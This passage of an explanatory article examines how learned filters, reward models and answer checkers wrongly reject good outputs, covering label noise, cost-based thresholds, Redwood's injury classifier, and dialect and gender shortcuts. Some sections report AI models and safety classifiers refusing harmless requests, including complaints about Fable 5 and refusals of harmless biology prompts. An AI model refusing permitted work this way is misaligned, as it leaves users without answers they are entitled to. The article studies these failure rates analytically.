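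Accuracy fell with more than four completions, which would be strange if the errors averaged out. Suppose each completion from a step reaches the right answer with probability s. With N completions, the step gets a good label with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. For s = 0.1, that is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. A value of 0.1 can mean that the step is wrong and the model occasionally corrects it, or that the step is right and the rest of the problem is hard. More completions therefore produce more wrong labels in the first case and fewer in the second. Adding completions can't distinguish the two cases, because the label measures the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct.

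Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models and had expected to use the method themselves, tested what a filter learns from such labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from completions, from a larger language model that judged each step, and from people. In one test, the model had to choose the best of eight solutions to a problem. In the other, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there wasn't one. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The last two columns are for Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench.

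| Source of labels | Training samples | Correct answers, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 | First errors located | Flawless solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% | 45.6% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% | 13.7% |

The filter trained on completions rejected almost half of the error-free solutions to hard problems. This would be expected if its labels marked correct steps as bad whenever the remaining work was difficult. The filter had the highest F1 of the three filters on the easiest problems, where a correct step nearly always leads to a correct answer.

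A filter trained on the original Math-Shepherd labels missed most errors that left the final answer correct. In the 259 Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that have a wrong step but a correct final answer, it located the error 1.2% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a filter trained on human labels. This failure follows from the labelling method, because a wrong step that can still lead to the right answer is likely to get a good label.

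Whether these labels are wrong depends on what the filter is for. The filter trained on completions was slightly better than the other two at picking solutions with correct answers, which is close to what its labels measure. A majority vote beat all three, with 66.2%. The same labels are biased if the filter is meant to check the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues kept a solution for training only if the complet labels and the judge model's labels put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. The resulting filter did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A larger set filtered the same way produced a 7-billion-parameter model with an F1 of 73.5. If two judges each mislabel 20% of steps independently, keeping only the steps they agree on lowers the error rate to about 6%.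 The two sources here should err fairly independently, because the completion labels depend on what happens after the step and the judge's labels depend on the step itself. When both make the same mistake, the wrong label stays in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling a step good only if more than one of its eight completions succeeded, and every increase in this threshold made the filter worse. Yet *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps labelled good on very few successes behave like bad steps mislabelled as good, and harm training. Both findings make sense if these steps are a mixture of bad steps that a completion happened to recover from and correct steps in hard problems. Labelling them all good or all bad would then be wrong for many of them, so it may be better to leave them out.

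*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared completion labels with the human labels in PRM800K, a large set of solution steps. The labels agreed only 61% to 67% of the time, and using larger models to complete the solutions didn't raise agreement. Human error probably explains some of the disagreement, since Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. If those errors are independent of the completion errors, the completion labels are about 68% to 78% accurate.

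To improve the labels, Xie and colleagues first had a language model read the successful completions. If a completion had succeeded by correcting the step in question, they counted it as a failure. This raised the filter's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3, although the accuracies they report imply about 47. They then trained the filter repeatedly, each time replacing any label that differed greatly from the filter's own score with that score, and F1 rose to 57.4. This relabelling assumes that when the two disagree strongly, the label is usually wrong and the filter right. They justify it by saying that little noise remained after the first stage, but the labels still disagreed with the human ones about 30% of the time.

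The second stage was meant mainly to fix bad labels on correct steps, but it did little of this on hard problems. On a set of olympiad problems, the share of first errors located rose from 12.6% with the original labels to 35.8% after both stages, while the share of flawless solutions rejected barely changed, from 39.9% to 39.5%. A filter that has learned to reject correct steps in hard problems gives them low scores, which match the bad labels, so the labels are not changed. Zhang and colleagues trained a filter on labels confirmed by a second judge, and it rejected 14.5% of the flawless solutions on the same problems, though it also had far more training data.

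## Setting the threshold and counting what rejection costs

The best threshold for a filter's scores depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common bad outputs are. The harm from a wrong rejection depends on what happens next, since a user who gets another output a second later loses very little.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that giving a reader an unfaithful summary does five times as much harm as withholding a faithful one. Count a wrong rejection as a cost of 1, and let p be the probability that a summary is faithful. Keeping the summary then costs 5 × (1 − p) on average, and discarding it costs p. Keeping is cheaper when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. In general,

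keep if p ≥ A / (A + R)

where A is the cost of a wrong acceptance and R the cost of a wrong rejection. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and points out that it can be right to treat something as bad when it is probably good.

The table groups the 10,000 summaries from the first section by their probability of being faithful. The group sizes are invented but consistent with the original filter, which keeps the top three groups.

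| Probability of being faithful | Faithful | Unfaithful | Cost of keeping the group | Cost of discarding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4,900 | 100 | 500 | 4,900 |
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 67% | 600 | 300 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 40% | 400 | 600 | 3,000 | 400 |
| 14% | 300 | 1,800 | 9,000 | 300 |

The original filter has a total cost of 3,700. A threshold of 83% keeps only the top group and lowers the cost to 2,600. Wrong acceptances fall from 600 to 100, but wrong rejections triple from 700 to 2,100, which is 30% of all faithful summaries. J falls slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67, because its formula leaves out the costs. A builder who chose the threshold with the highest J would keep the top two groups, for a total cost of 2,800.

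The rule requires the filter's scores to be true probabilities, but often they aren't, for instance because noisy labels have shifted them. If the scores still rank outputs correctly, the builder can try different thresholds on a labelled sample and choose the one whose errors do the least total harm. Another common approach is to include each unfaithful example five times in the training data and use a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proves that this is equivalent in theory to a threshold of 5/6, but argues that it has little effect on some standard learning methods. He recommends leaving the training data unchanged and adjusting the threshold instead.

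The costs alone determine the threshold for a true probability, but the probability itself depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose the summariser gets worse, so that 30% of its summaries are faithful instead of 70%. The odds that any summary is faithful (the chance that it is divided by the chance that it isn't) are multiplied by (3/7) / (7/3), or about 0.18. A summary that scored 98% now has a 90% chance of being faithful, and one that scored 80% has a 42% chance. To keep applying the 83% rule, the builder has to raise the threshold on the old scores to about 96.5%. If the summariser instead improves until 95% of its summaries are faithful, the threshold on the old scores falls to about 38%. These figures use Elkan's correction, which assumes that only the proportion of faithful summaries changes, not what the faithful and unfaithful ones are like. A better summariser may break that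 assumption, because its remaining errors tend to be harder to spot.

Costs can also differ from one output to the next. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely. By the same reasoning, a summary of a patient's medical record may need a higher threshold than a summary of a film review.

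The cost of rejection is easy to get wrong. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with costs of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so every refusal must have the same cost. Consistent figures would be 0 for a refusal, a gain of 1 for a repaid loan and a loss of 5 for a default. Both sets of figures put the threshold for lending at an 83% chance of repayment, but they give different totals, which matters when the bank compares groups of applicants.

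The loss from rejecting a good output is its value minus the value of whatever the user gets instead. If a filter rejects a good summary and the reader gets nothing, the reader loses the summary's full value. If the summariser can write another one immediately, the loss may be close to zero, and the builder can set a much stricter threshold.

### Redwood's injury filter

The story filter that Ziegler and colleagues built at Redwood Research is an extreme case of this. They treated an injury in the generated text as a catastrophic failure, so they wanted the strictest threshold that still left them with good stories.

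The generator was a 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction. Contractors labelled a snippet (the story opening plus the generated sentence) as injurious if the generated sentence described a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death also counted.

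The training set had 166,210 labelled snippets. Only 2.4% of ordinary snippets were injurious, so the team searched for snippets likely to be injurious, using rules such as "sliced" appearing with a weapon but no food. This raised the injurious share to about 10%. More than 100 people supplied labels, but 25 of them supplied over 95%, and most snippets were labelled only once.

The team counted "Unsure" as injurious and generally took the more injurious answer when labellers were tied. It also repeated injurious snippets up to five times in training, which seemed to help, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Contractors then looked for injurious snippets that the classifier missed, and the team trained three more versions on the snippets the contractors found.

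To set the threshold, the team had to measure how much filtering harmed the stories. Contractors compared pairs of continuations from the unfiltered generator and picked the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. The team could then calculate the win rate of the continuations that passed the filter, for any classifier and threshold. A win rate of 50% would mean that filtering did no harm. A high score means a high risk of injury, so a lower threshold is stricter. The team chose the lowest threshold for which the bottom of the win rate's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

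The team tested each version on about 100,000 new snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, and repeated the quality comparison with fresh continuations of 5,000 story openings.

| Version | Threshold | Injurious snippets missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.17% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Second | 0.21% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Third | 0.17% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
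| Fourth | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The preferences have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. All four are slightly below 50%, so filtering probably harmed quality, but very little.

The team never said how much worse a missed injury is than a wrong rejection, but if the classifier's scores were true probabilities, rejecting anything with a 0.2% risk would imply that a missed injury is about 500 times as bad. The implied ratio is probably higher, because injuries were far more common in the training data than in ordinary stories, so the classifier likely overestimates the risk.

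Missing 2 of 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 0.30%. Even with 100,000 labelled snippets, the test can't show which version misses least. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The four versions missed four different snippets in total, and the team considered only one of them clearly injurious. In another, a character tells a friend that he "didn't look so good" last time, which might mean he was hurt or only drunk.

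### A quarter of the harmless text

The filter rejected a quarter of harmless snippets, but quality barely fell because the generator could try again, up to 100 times per story. A wrong rejection used a little computing time, and the next attempt was usually about as good.

Average preference therefore can't show which kinds of harmless text the filter removes. Suppose a quarter of all harmless continuations were tense scenes, and readers liked them exactly as much as the rest. A filter that removed all of them would still get a preference of 50%.

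Redwood's figures suggest that the rejections were concentrated in certain stories. The filter rejected about 25% of randomly chosen snippets, but 50–60% of the continuations proposed during generation. The second figure is higher because a story whose continuations usually fail needs many more attempts before one passes. Suppose the filter rejects 20% of continuations for 90 stories and 90% for another 10. It rejects 27% of random continuations. But the 90 easy stories need about 112 attempts in total and the 10 hard ones need 100, so the filter rejects 53% of all attempts.

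For some story openings, no continuation passed, and the team counted these as losses in the quality comparison. One such opening described soldiers gagging at the smell of blood, and in another a character recalled that someone had died in his arms. All four versions also rejected a harmless sentence about a cracked mirror, in a story where a character had just cut his face. These examples suggest that the filter removed harmless sentences more often from violent or sad scenes than from others, but there are too few to show how much more often. Measuring that would require carefully reading a sample of the discarded text.

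The same problem would affect the summary filter. A threshold of 83% keeps half of the summaries. If every attempt had a 50% chance of passing, ten attempts would leave only about one document in 1,000 without a summary. But if the filter rejects nearly every summary of a long document, most long documents will have no summary after ten attempts, even though the summaries readers receive may look excellent on average.

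Redwood later judged the project more harshly than it had in its first announcement. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), a post under his forum name, Ziegler wrote that the team had "[fallen] well short" of its original aim, a system that never produced an injurious continuation as far as anyone could tell. Failures still turned up in random samples, and the extra rounds of training hadn't made them rarer. He regretted that the announcement's tone had misleadingly suggested success. But he didn't think the project proved the aim impossible, since mistakes in the training process could explain the results. Part of the problem was that the classifier was small and sometimes failed to recognize that a sentence involved an injury. The reassessment is mostly about missed injuries. Rejecting a quarter of the harmless text had mattered little in this project, but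 it would matter more for a filter whose users can't simply ask for another output.

### Refusals in deployed systems

Chatbot developers use classifiers to block requests for help with dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several figures on how often its classifiers block harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless queries to be practical. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the random sample of 5,000 used for the test. The increase wasn't statistically significant.

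A later system, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of use with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage screens every exchange using little compute and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing it. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses extra compute but doesn't by itself deny the user an answer. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives the 0.05% as a share of all production traffic, which would include correct refusals. The difference hardly matters if almost all the traffic is harmless.

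Anthropic chose a much stricter setting for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports customers' complaints that the model refused harmless questions, and quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and some triggers are correct.

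According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Blocked queries went to a less capable model, Opus 5, so users usually got a worse answer rather than none. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Because the new classifier was better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, the reduction didn't necessarily add risk, whereas simply loosening the threshold would have. Anthropic still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology, and acknowledges blocking a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

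Averages over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few users, as they did with Redwood's stories. If 1% of harmless queries were about chemistry or biology, and all the wrong refusals were among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a 5% rate for those queries. *BioFirewall* (2026), an outside test, gives some idea of how high the rate can be in a sensitive field. Given 100 harmless stand-ins for protein sequences to screen, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The test doesn't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a classifier, but either one leaves a biologist without an answer.

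## How filters come to reject good outputs for the wrong reason

The summary filter rejects 700 of 7,000 faithful summaries, a 10% rate that many builders would accept. But suppose someone sorts those summaries by the kind of English they use.

| Faithful summaries | Total | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-standard English | 560 | 252 | 45% |
| Standard English | 6,440 | 448 | 7% |
| All | 7,000 | 700 | 10% |

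Summaries in non-standard English make up 8% of faithful summaries but 36% of those the filter wrongly rejects. The overall rate of wrong rejections looks acceptable only because this group is small. If the filter were used in a service where 40% of faithful summaries were in non-standard English, it would wrongly reject 22% of all faithful summaries.

### How a feature gets its weight

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data without being part of the quality the filter is meant to measure. Suppose 24% of the training summaries labelled bad are in a non-standard dialect of English, compared with 6% of those labelled good. Perhaps annotators found dialect harder to check and marked doubtful cases as bad, or most of the dialect examples came from an old, inaccurate summariser. Either would give the filter the same training signal as a real link between dialect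 and faithfulness.

By Bayes' rule, if dialect is independent of the other evidence, non-standard English divides the odds that a summary is good by 24/6, or 4. If a summary's content gives it an 80% chance of being faithful, its odds fall from 4 to 1 to even, a 50% chance. With a threshold of 60%, the filter keeps the standard English version and discards the non-standard one, although both state the same facts. A summary whose content gives it a 98% chance drops only to 92%, so the filter keeps it. Shortcuts therefore do the most harm to good outputs whose content gives weaker evidence of quality.

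If dialect correlates with unfaithfulness in the outputs the filter will process, using it makes the filter more accurate on average, but the filter still penalizes faithful summaries in dialect for the errors of others. If the correlation existed only in the training data, using dialect also makes the filter less accurate.

A gap like the one in the table doesn't prove that the filter uses a shortcut, since the summaries in non-standard English might come from documents that are harder to summarise. The direct test is to rewrite a summary in standard English, keeping every fact, and compare the two scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran a test of this kind with their Wikipedia-style rewriting.

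### Judging a translation without the original

*Quality estimation* predicts how good a machine translation is from only the source sentence and the translation. Builders use the scores to filter training data and to choose between candidate translations. The training label is often the number of edits a translator makes to correct the machine's output, relative to the length of the sentence.

A fluent translation can mean the opposite of its source, so a quality estimator needs both texts. *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) trained models that were given only the translation. On five of eight test sets, these models' scores correlated with the labels at least 90% as strongly as those of models given both texts.

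Some of that performance is legitimate, because a garbled translation is bad regardless of the source text. Some of it came from accidental patterns in the data. Quotation marks, for example, correlated with the labels, although they have almost no bearing on whether a translation preserves the meaning. Edit counts are prone to such patterns because replacing one style of quotation mark with another counts as an edit. The labels were also skewed towards good translations, which left few examples of serious errors to learn from.

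When Sun and colleagues shuffled the sources, so that translations were paired with the wrong sentences, the correlation was near zero. But an estimator can react to such an obvious mismatch and still miss a dropped "not". They concluded that the models might capture how fluent a translation is and how complex its source is, but couldn't effectively judge whether a translation preserved the source's meaning.

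*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a general test for shortcuts, in which a model is trained on only part of the input. The tester removes the rest of the input from both the training and test examples, trains a model from scratch on what is left, and measures its accuracy. For the summary filter, that would mean training on summaries without their source documents. High accuracy would show that a filter could learn to predict the labels without checking any facts. It wouldn't show that the existing filter does so, because a model that sees both texts may use both.

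Low accuracy is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues altered SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether the first implies or contradicts the second. They added a code word to each sentence so that each pair of code words identified the label, but neither word did alone. A test that shows a model only one sentence therefore can't detect the code words, even though a model that sees both sentences can use them to get a perfect score without understanding either sentence.

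The same could happen with summaries if annotators tended to approve short summaries of short documents and long summaries of long ones, and to reject the rest. The two lengths together would then predict the labels, though neither would alone.

Feng and colleagues also found a shortcut of this kind in the original SNLI. A model that saw only the second sentence reached an accuracy of 70.1%. A model that also saw the last noun of the first sentence reached 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. In one of these, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The noun alone doesn't contradict the sentence, but people in training examples that mention a camera tend to be smiling. Nobody would notice this pattern by reading examples one at a time.

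After Sun and colleagues identified problems with the old quality-estimation data, a new dataset called MLQE was built in a way that addresses them. Raters scored translations directly from 0 to 100, so the scores don't depend on how edits are counted. Bad translations are also better represented, because the dataset includes languages such as Nepali and Sinhala, for which machine translation was still poor. However, direct ratings can have biases of their own.

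Later estimators do have an unwanted preference for masculine translations. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven of them on English sentences that don't reveal a person's gender, translated into languages whose grammar does. Professional translators wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence, identical except for the gendered words. Both versions are correct, but most estimators scored the masculine one higher.

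A small difference in scores can lead a filter to reject many more outputs of one kind if many outputs lie near the threshold. When one estimator scored Italian translations, a typical filtering threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones, so it rejected feminine translations about one and a half times as often. Zaranis and colleagues didn't trace the preference to particular training labels, so it may have come from the text the underlying language models learned from.

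Choosing the version of an estimator with the lower overall error rate can make the gender gap worse. In another test, the preceding sentence revealed the person's gender, and the estimator had to score the matching translation higher. CometKiwi 22 failed 28% of the time, with slightly fewer errors for women than for men. When the team also supplied a machine translation of the preceding sentence, the error rate fell to 19%, but the rate for women was 6.7 times the rate for men, averaged over eight languages.

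Equal scores don't show that a model can recognize the correct gender either. The language model Mistral 7B scored masculine and feminine translations almost equally when either was correct. But when the source sentence made the gender clear, it failed to prefer the correct form 74% of the time, counting ties as failures. It showed little bias mainly because it seldom distinguished the two forms.

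### Dialect in toxicity filters and reward models

Toxicity filters, which remove insults and hate speech, were an early example of filters learning a shortcut from their labels. In 2019, Sap and colleagues examined tweets that annotators had labelled to train such filters. The annotators had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and filters trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in the dialect as to flag others. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect, so part of the difference in labels came from how annotators read the tweets.

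Two 2021 studies examined the effect in language models. Xu and colleagues used several methods to make a model less toxic and found that each made it worse at handling African American English and text mentioning minority groups. Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss for text by and about marginalised groups. They also found that after they had strongly reduced a model's toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the remaining high toxicity scores, so many of the outputs the filter still flagged were probably harmless.

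Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in reward models, which learn from people's preferences between answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, they tested 17 models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They rewrote all the texts in African American Language (their preferred term), using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had helped check. After the rewriting, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

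In one case, the prompt asked for the PIN to a partner's phone. The reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but it reversed that ranking when the text was rewritten in the dialect. So the dialect affected how accurately the model scored the content as well as how it scored the wording.

It is less clear whether reward models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of the rewritten answers, but the rewriting rules produce text that readers had rated as only moderately natural, so the models may have been penalising stilted writing. Mire and colleagues also collected 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, mostly from tweets. On these, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference.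 This test is also inconclusive, because the texts had no prompt, which is unusual for a reward model.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found that the direction of the bias depends on the task. In tests on matched texts, every model gave higher reward scores to standard English on some kinds of task and to African American English on others. When the models scored single word fragments, those found only in African American English scored higher than those found only in standard English. A list of penalised words therefore wouldn't explain the bias, and deleting such words wouldn't remove it.

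So even the summary filter's breakdown by dialect could be too coarse. If the filter rejected too many dialect summaries of medical articles and too few of sports reports, the two errors could cancel, and the overall rate for dialect would look normal.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

Rule-based answer checkers, which aren't trained, also reject good outputs for the wrong reason. A checker extracts the final answer to a maths problem, standardises its format and compares it with an answer key. Whoever writes the rules decides which differences matter, and the checker rejects correct answers in any form the writer didn't anticipate. A filter trained on the checker's results would learn to prefer the expected format.

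In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a widely used checker was wrong when it rejected an answer. They had a small reasoning model answer about 250,000 problems four times each, then collected the 226,000 answers that the checker rejected even though they had the required layout. Two larger language models judged these answers again, and both considered 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those 87,000 themselves and found only one mistake.

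The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with the summary filter's 10%. If nearly all of the million or so answers had the required layout, and those the checker accepted were correct, then the checker accepted about 774,000 correct answers and rejected about 87,000. That means it wrongly rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers. The number of wrong rejections may be higher, because Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as wrong only when both judges agreed the answer was correct.

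These rejections were spread unevenly. More than half of the rejected answers to problems from one source, a collection of Chinese school maths, were correct. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality. The subject matters too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct maths answers on average, but 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

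In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoided needing a second judge by constructing answers that were certain to be correct. She took 4,990 answers from maths datasets and templates and changed their form but not their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a proven error. The four checkers she tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two of them were the same software with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. Both accepted the fraction 1/2 written in LaTeX, the usual code for typesetting mathematics, but rejected it when a full stop was added.

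Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the errors in Xin's test of that software's default setting. The setting does handle such changes poorly, rejecting 37% of the rewrites that made them and only about 3% of the others. But about half of her rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, so her percentages partly reflect her choice of tests rather than what models write. This may explain why Xu and colleagues found that ordinary language was the main cause.

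Another checker never rejected a correct answer it could read, but it returned no verdict on 13% of correct answers. A program that treats a missing verdict as a rejection loses those answers too. But more forgiving rules can let wrong answers through. To allow for rounding, the same checker accepted any number within 0.01% of the answer key, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000.

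### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to collect *balanced data*, in which the suspect feature is equally common among good and bad examples. This worked for length when Nait Saada and colleagues matched the lengths of their trusted texts and web pages. If the labels are biased, though, collecting more of them in the same way won't help. Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests changing the instructions first, so that annotators don't mistake dialect for offence.

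*Reweighting by group* gets the same balance from existing data. In the example at the start of this section, 24% of the bad summaries and 6% of the good ones were in non-standard English. If each bad summary in non-standard English counts as about 0.2 of an example, that group's share of the bad examples falls to 6%, and dialect no longer predicts the label on its own. But the filter would learn less about what makes such a summary unfaithful, because with 1,000 bad summaries, the 240 in non-standard English would count as only about 49. Any wrong labels in the group also remain in the data.

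Both methods require the builder to identify and measure the shortcut. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every shortcut a model could use. Their example is SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers picked wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. A stronger model, BERT, solved it easily, possibly using patterns that the simple classifiers had missed.

*Paired examples* control for everything except the feature that changes. If the training data contains each summary in both standard and non-standard English with the same label, dialect can't help predict the labels of those pairs. One careful fact-check also provides the label for both versions. The training data also needs pairs in which a fact changes and so does the label. Otherwise, the filter may learn to ignore small edits altogether, as Mistral 7B mostly did with gender.

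There is stronger evidence that pairs can find a shortcut than that they can remove one, because Zaranis and colleagues and Mire and colleagues used their pairs only as tests. In the dialect results, reward models responded differently to dialect produced by rules than to dialect written by people, so a filter trained on rule-produced dialect might still reject dialect that people write.

A *fallback judge* is a slower, more careful judge that rechecks only what the first filter rejects. The builder can use one without knowing the shortcut. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to do this and used it alongside the rule-based checker to assign rewards when training other models. It added 6% overhead to training and raised average accuracy on four maths tests by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another.

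Most of that gain came from one test, which the team built from questions whose answers are hard for rules to check. On the other three, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. These figures may be too low because the team marked those tests with the rule-based checker, which would miss correct answers in unusual formats. Other fallback judges and stronger checkers have also brought modest gains. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar combination that added 2.3 points while increasing training time by 25.7%. They also cite a checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but added only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

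They also note that Xu and colleagues don't report how often their judge accepts wrong answers. That rate matters because a fallback judge can only turn rejections into acceptances. Suppose a fallback judge rechecks the 3,100 summaries that the summary filter rejects, and accepts 80% of the 700 faithful ones and 10% of the 2,400 unfaithful ones.

| | Filter alone | With fallback judge |
|---|---|---|
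| Faithful summaries rejected | 700 | 140 |
| Unfaithful summaries kept | 600 | 840 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total cost if a wrong acceptance costs 5 and a wrong rejection 1 | 3,700 | 4,340 |

The judge removes four-fifths of the wrong rejections, but J stays the same and the total cost rises. With those costs, the judge lowers the total cost only if it accepts fewer than 112 of the 2,400 unfaithful summaries, or about 4.7%. It could accept a much larger share and still lower the total cost if the filter rejected mostly good outputs or if a wrong acceptance did little harm.

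A fallback judge can also share the first filter's shortcut. Suppose that, of the 560 faithful summaries it recovers, 426 are in standard English and 134 are not. The rate of wrong rejections falls from 10% to 2% overall and to 0.3% for standard English, but it is still 21% for non-standard English, which accounts for 84% of the remaining wrong rejections.

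## Checking the filter with a small trusted sample

The only way to discover that the summary filter rejects 45% of faithful summaries in non-standard English is to read some of the summaries it discarded. Wrong rejections otherwise go unnoticed because they don't prompt the complaints that wrong acceptances may eventually bring.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as one example. Courts learn whether defendants would come back only if the judge releases them before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive wherever past decisions screened people in or out, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases from medical testing, hiring, lending and content moderation.

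A learned filter's builder sees outcomes only for the cases that pass its threshold. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation and calls it naive to learn only from the accepted cases. If the builder of the summary filter retrains it on readers' complaints, the new labels cover only the 6,900 kept summaries. A filter that wrongly rejects dialect would get no new examples to correct that error.

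Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often can't fix selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced which cases were labelled. Reweighting needs at least a few labelled cases of every kind, and a fixed threshold leaves none below it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that every kind of case had some chance of being labelled, and that this chance didn't depend on anything unrecorded. GPT-3's filter, which kept a few low-scoring pages at random, would meet both conditions.

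Researchers who study courts can use differences between judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, let a model choose which of them to jail until it is as strict as another judge, and compare its results with that judge's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the near-random assignment of cases, since a person jailed by one judge might have been released by another. A builder who once ran a filter at a looser threshold has similar data. The builder can use the outputs kept then to see what any stricter threshold would lose, but can't learn from them about the outputs that the looser threshold discarded.

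Fortunately, the builder of a summary filter has an option that a court lacks. The discarded summaries still exist, and someone can read them.

### Auditing both piles

An *audit sample* is a small set of outputs, drawn at random from both those the filter kept and those it discarded, that someone judges carefully. For example, an expert might compare 200 kept and 200 discarded summaries with their source documents, without knowing which ones the filter kept.

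| | Judged | Faithful | Unfaithful | Summaries each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 200 | 183 | 17 | 6,900 / 200 = 34.5 |
| Discarded | 200 | 45 | 155 | 3,100 / 200 = 15.5 |

The 45 faithful discards represent 45 × 15.5, or about 698 good summaries lost. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.225 × 0.775 / 200) × 3,100 = 179

so the true number is probably between about 520 and 880. It is in fact 700. The 183 faithful summaries in the kept pile represent about 6,314, and the 17 unfaithful ones about 587. The two error rates follow:

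wrong-rejection rate = 698 / (698 + 6,314) = 10%

wrong-acceptance rate = 587 / (587 + 2,403) = 20%

The first has a margin of about 2 points and the second about 7.

Pooling the 400 judgements without weights would give a wrong-rejection rate of 45 / 228, or 20%, and a wrong-acceptance rate of 17 / 172, or 10%. These are almost exactly the reverse of the weighted rates, because the audit took equal numbers from piles of very different sizes.

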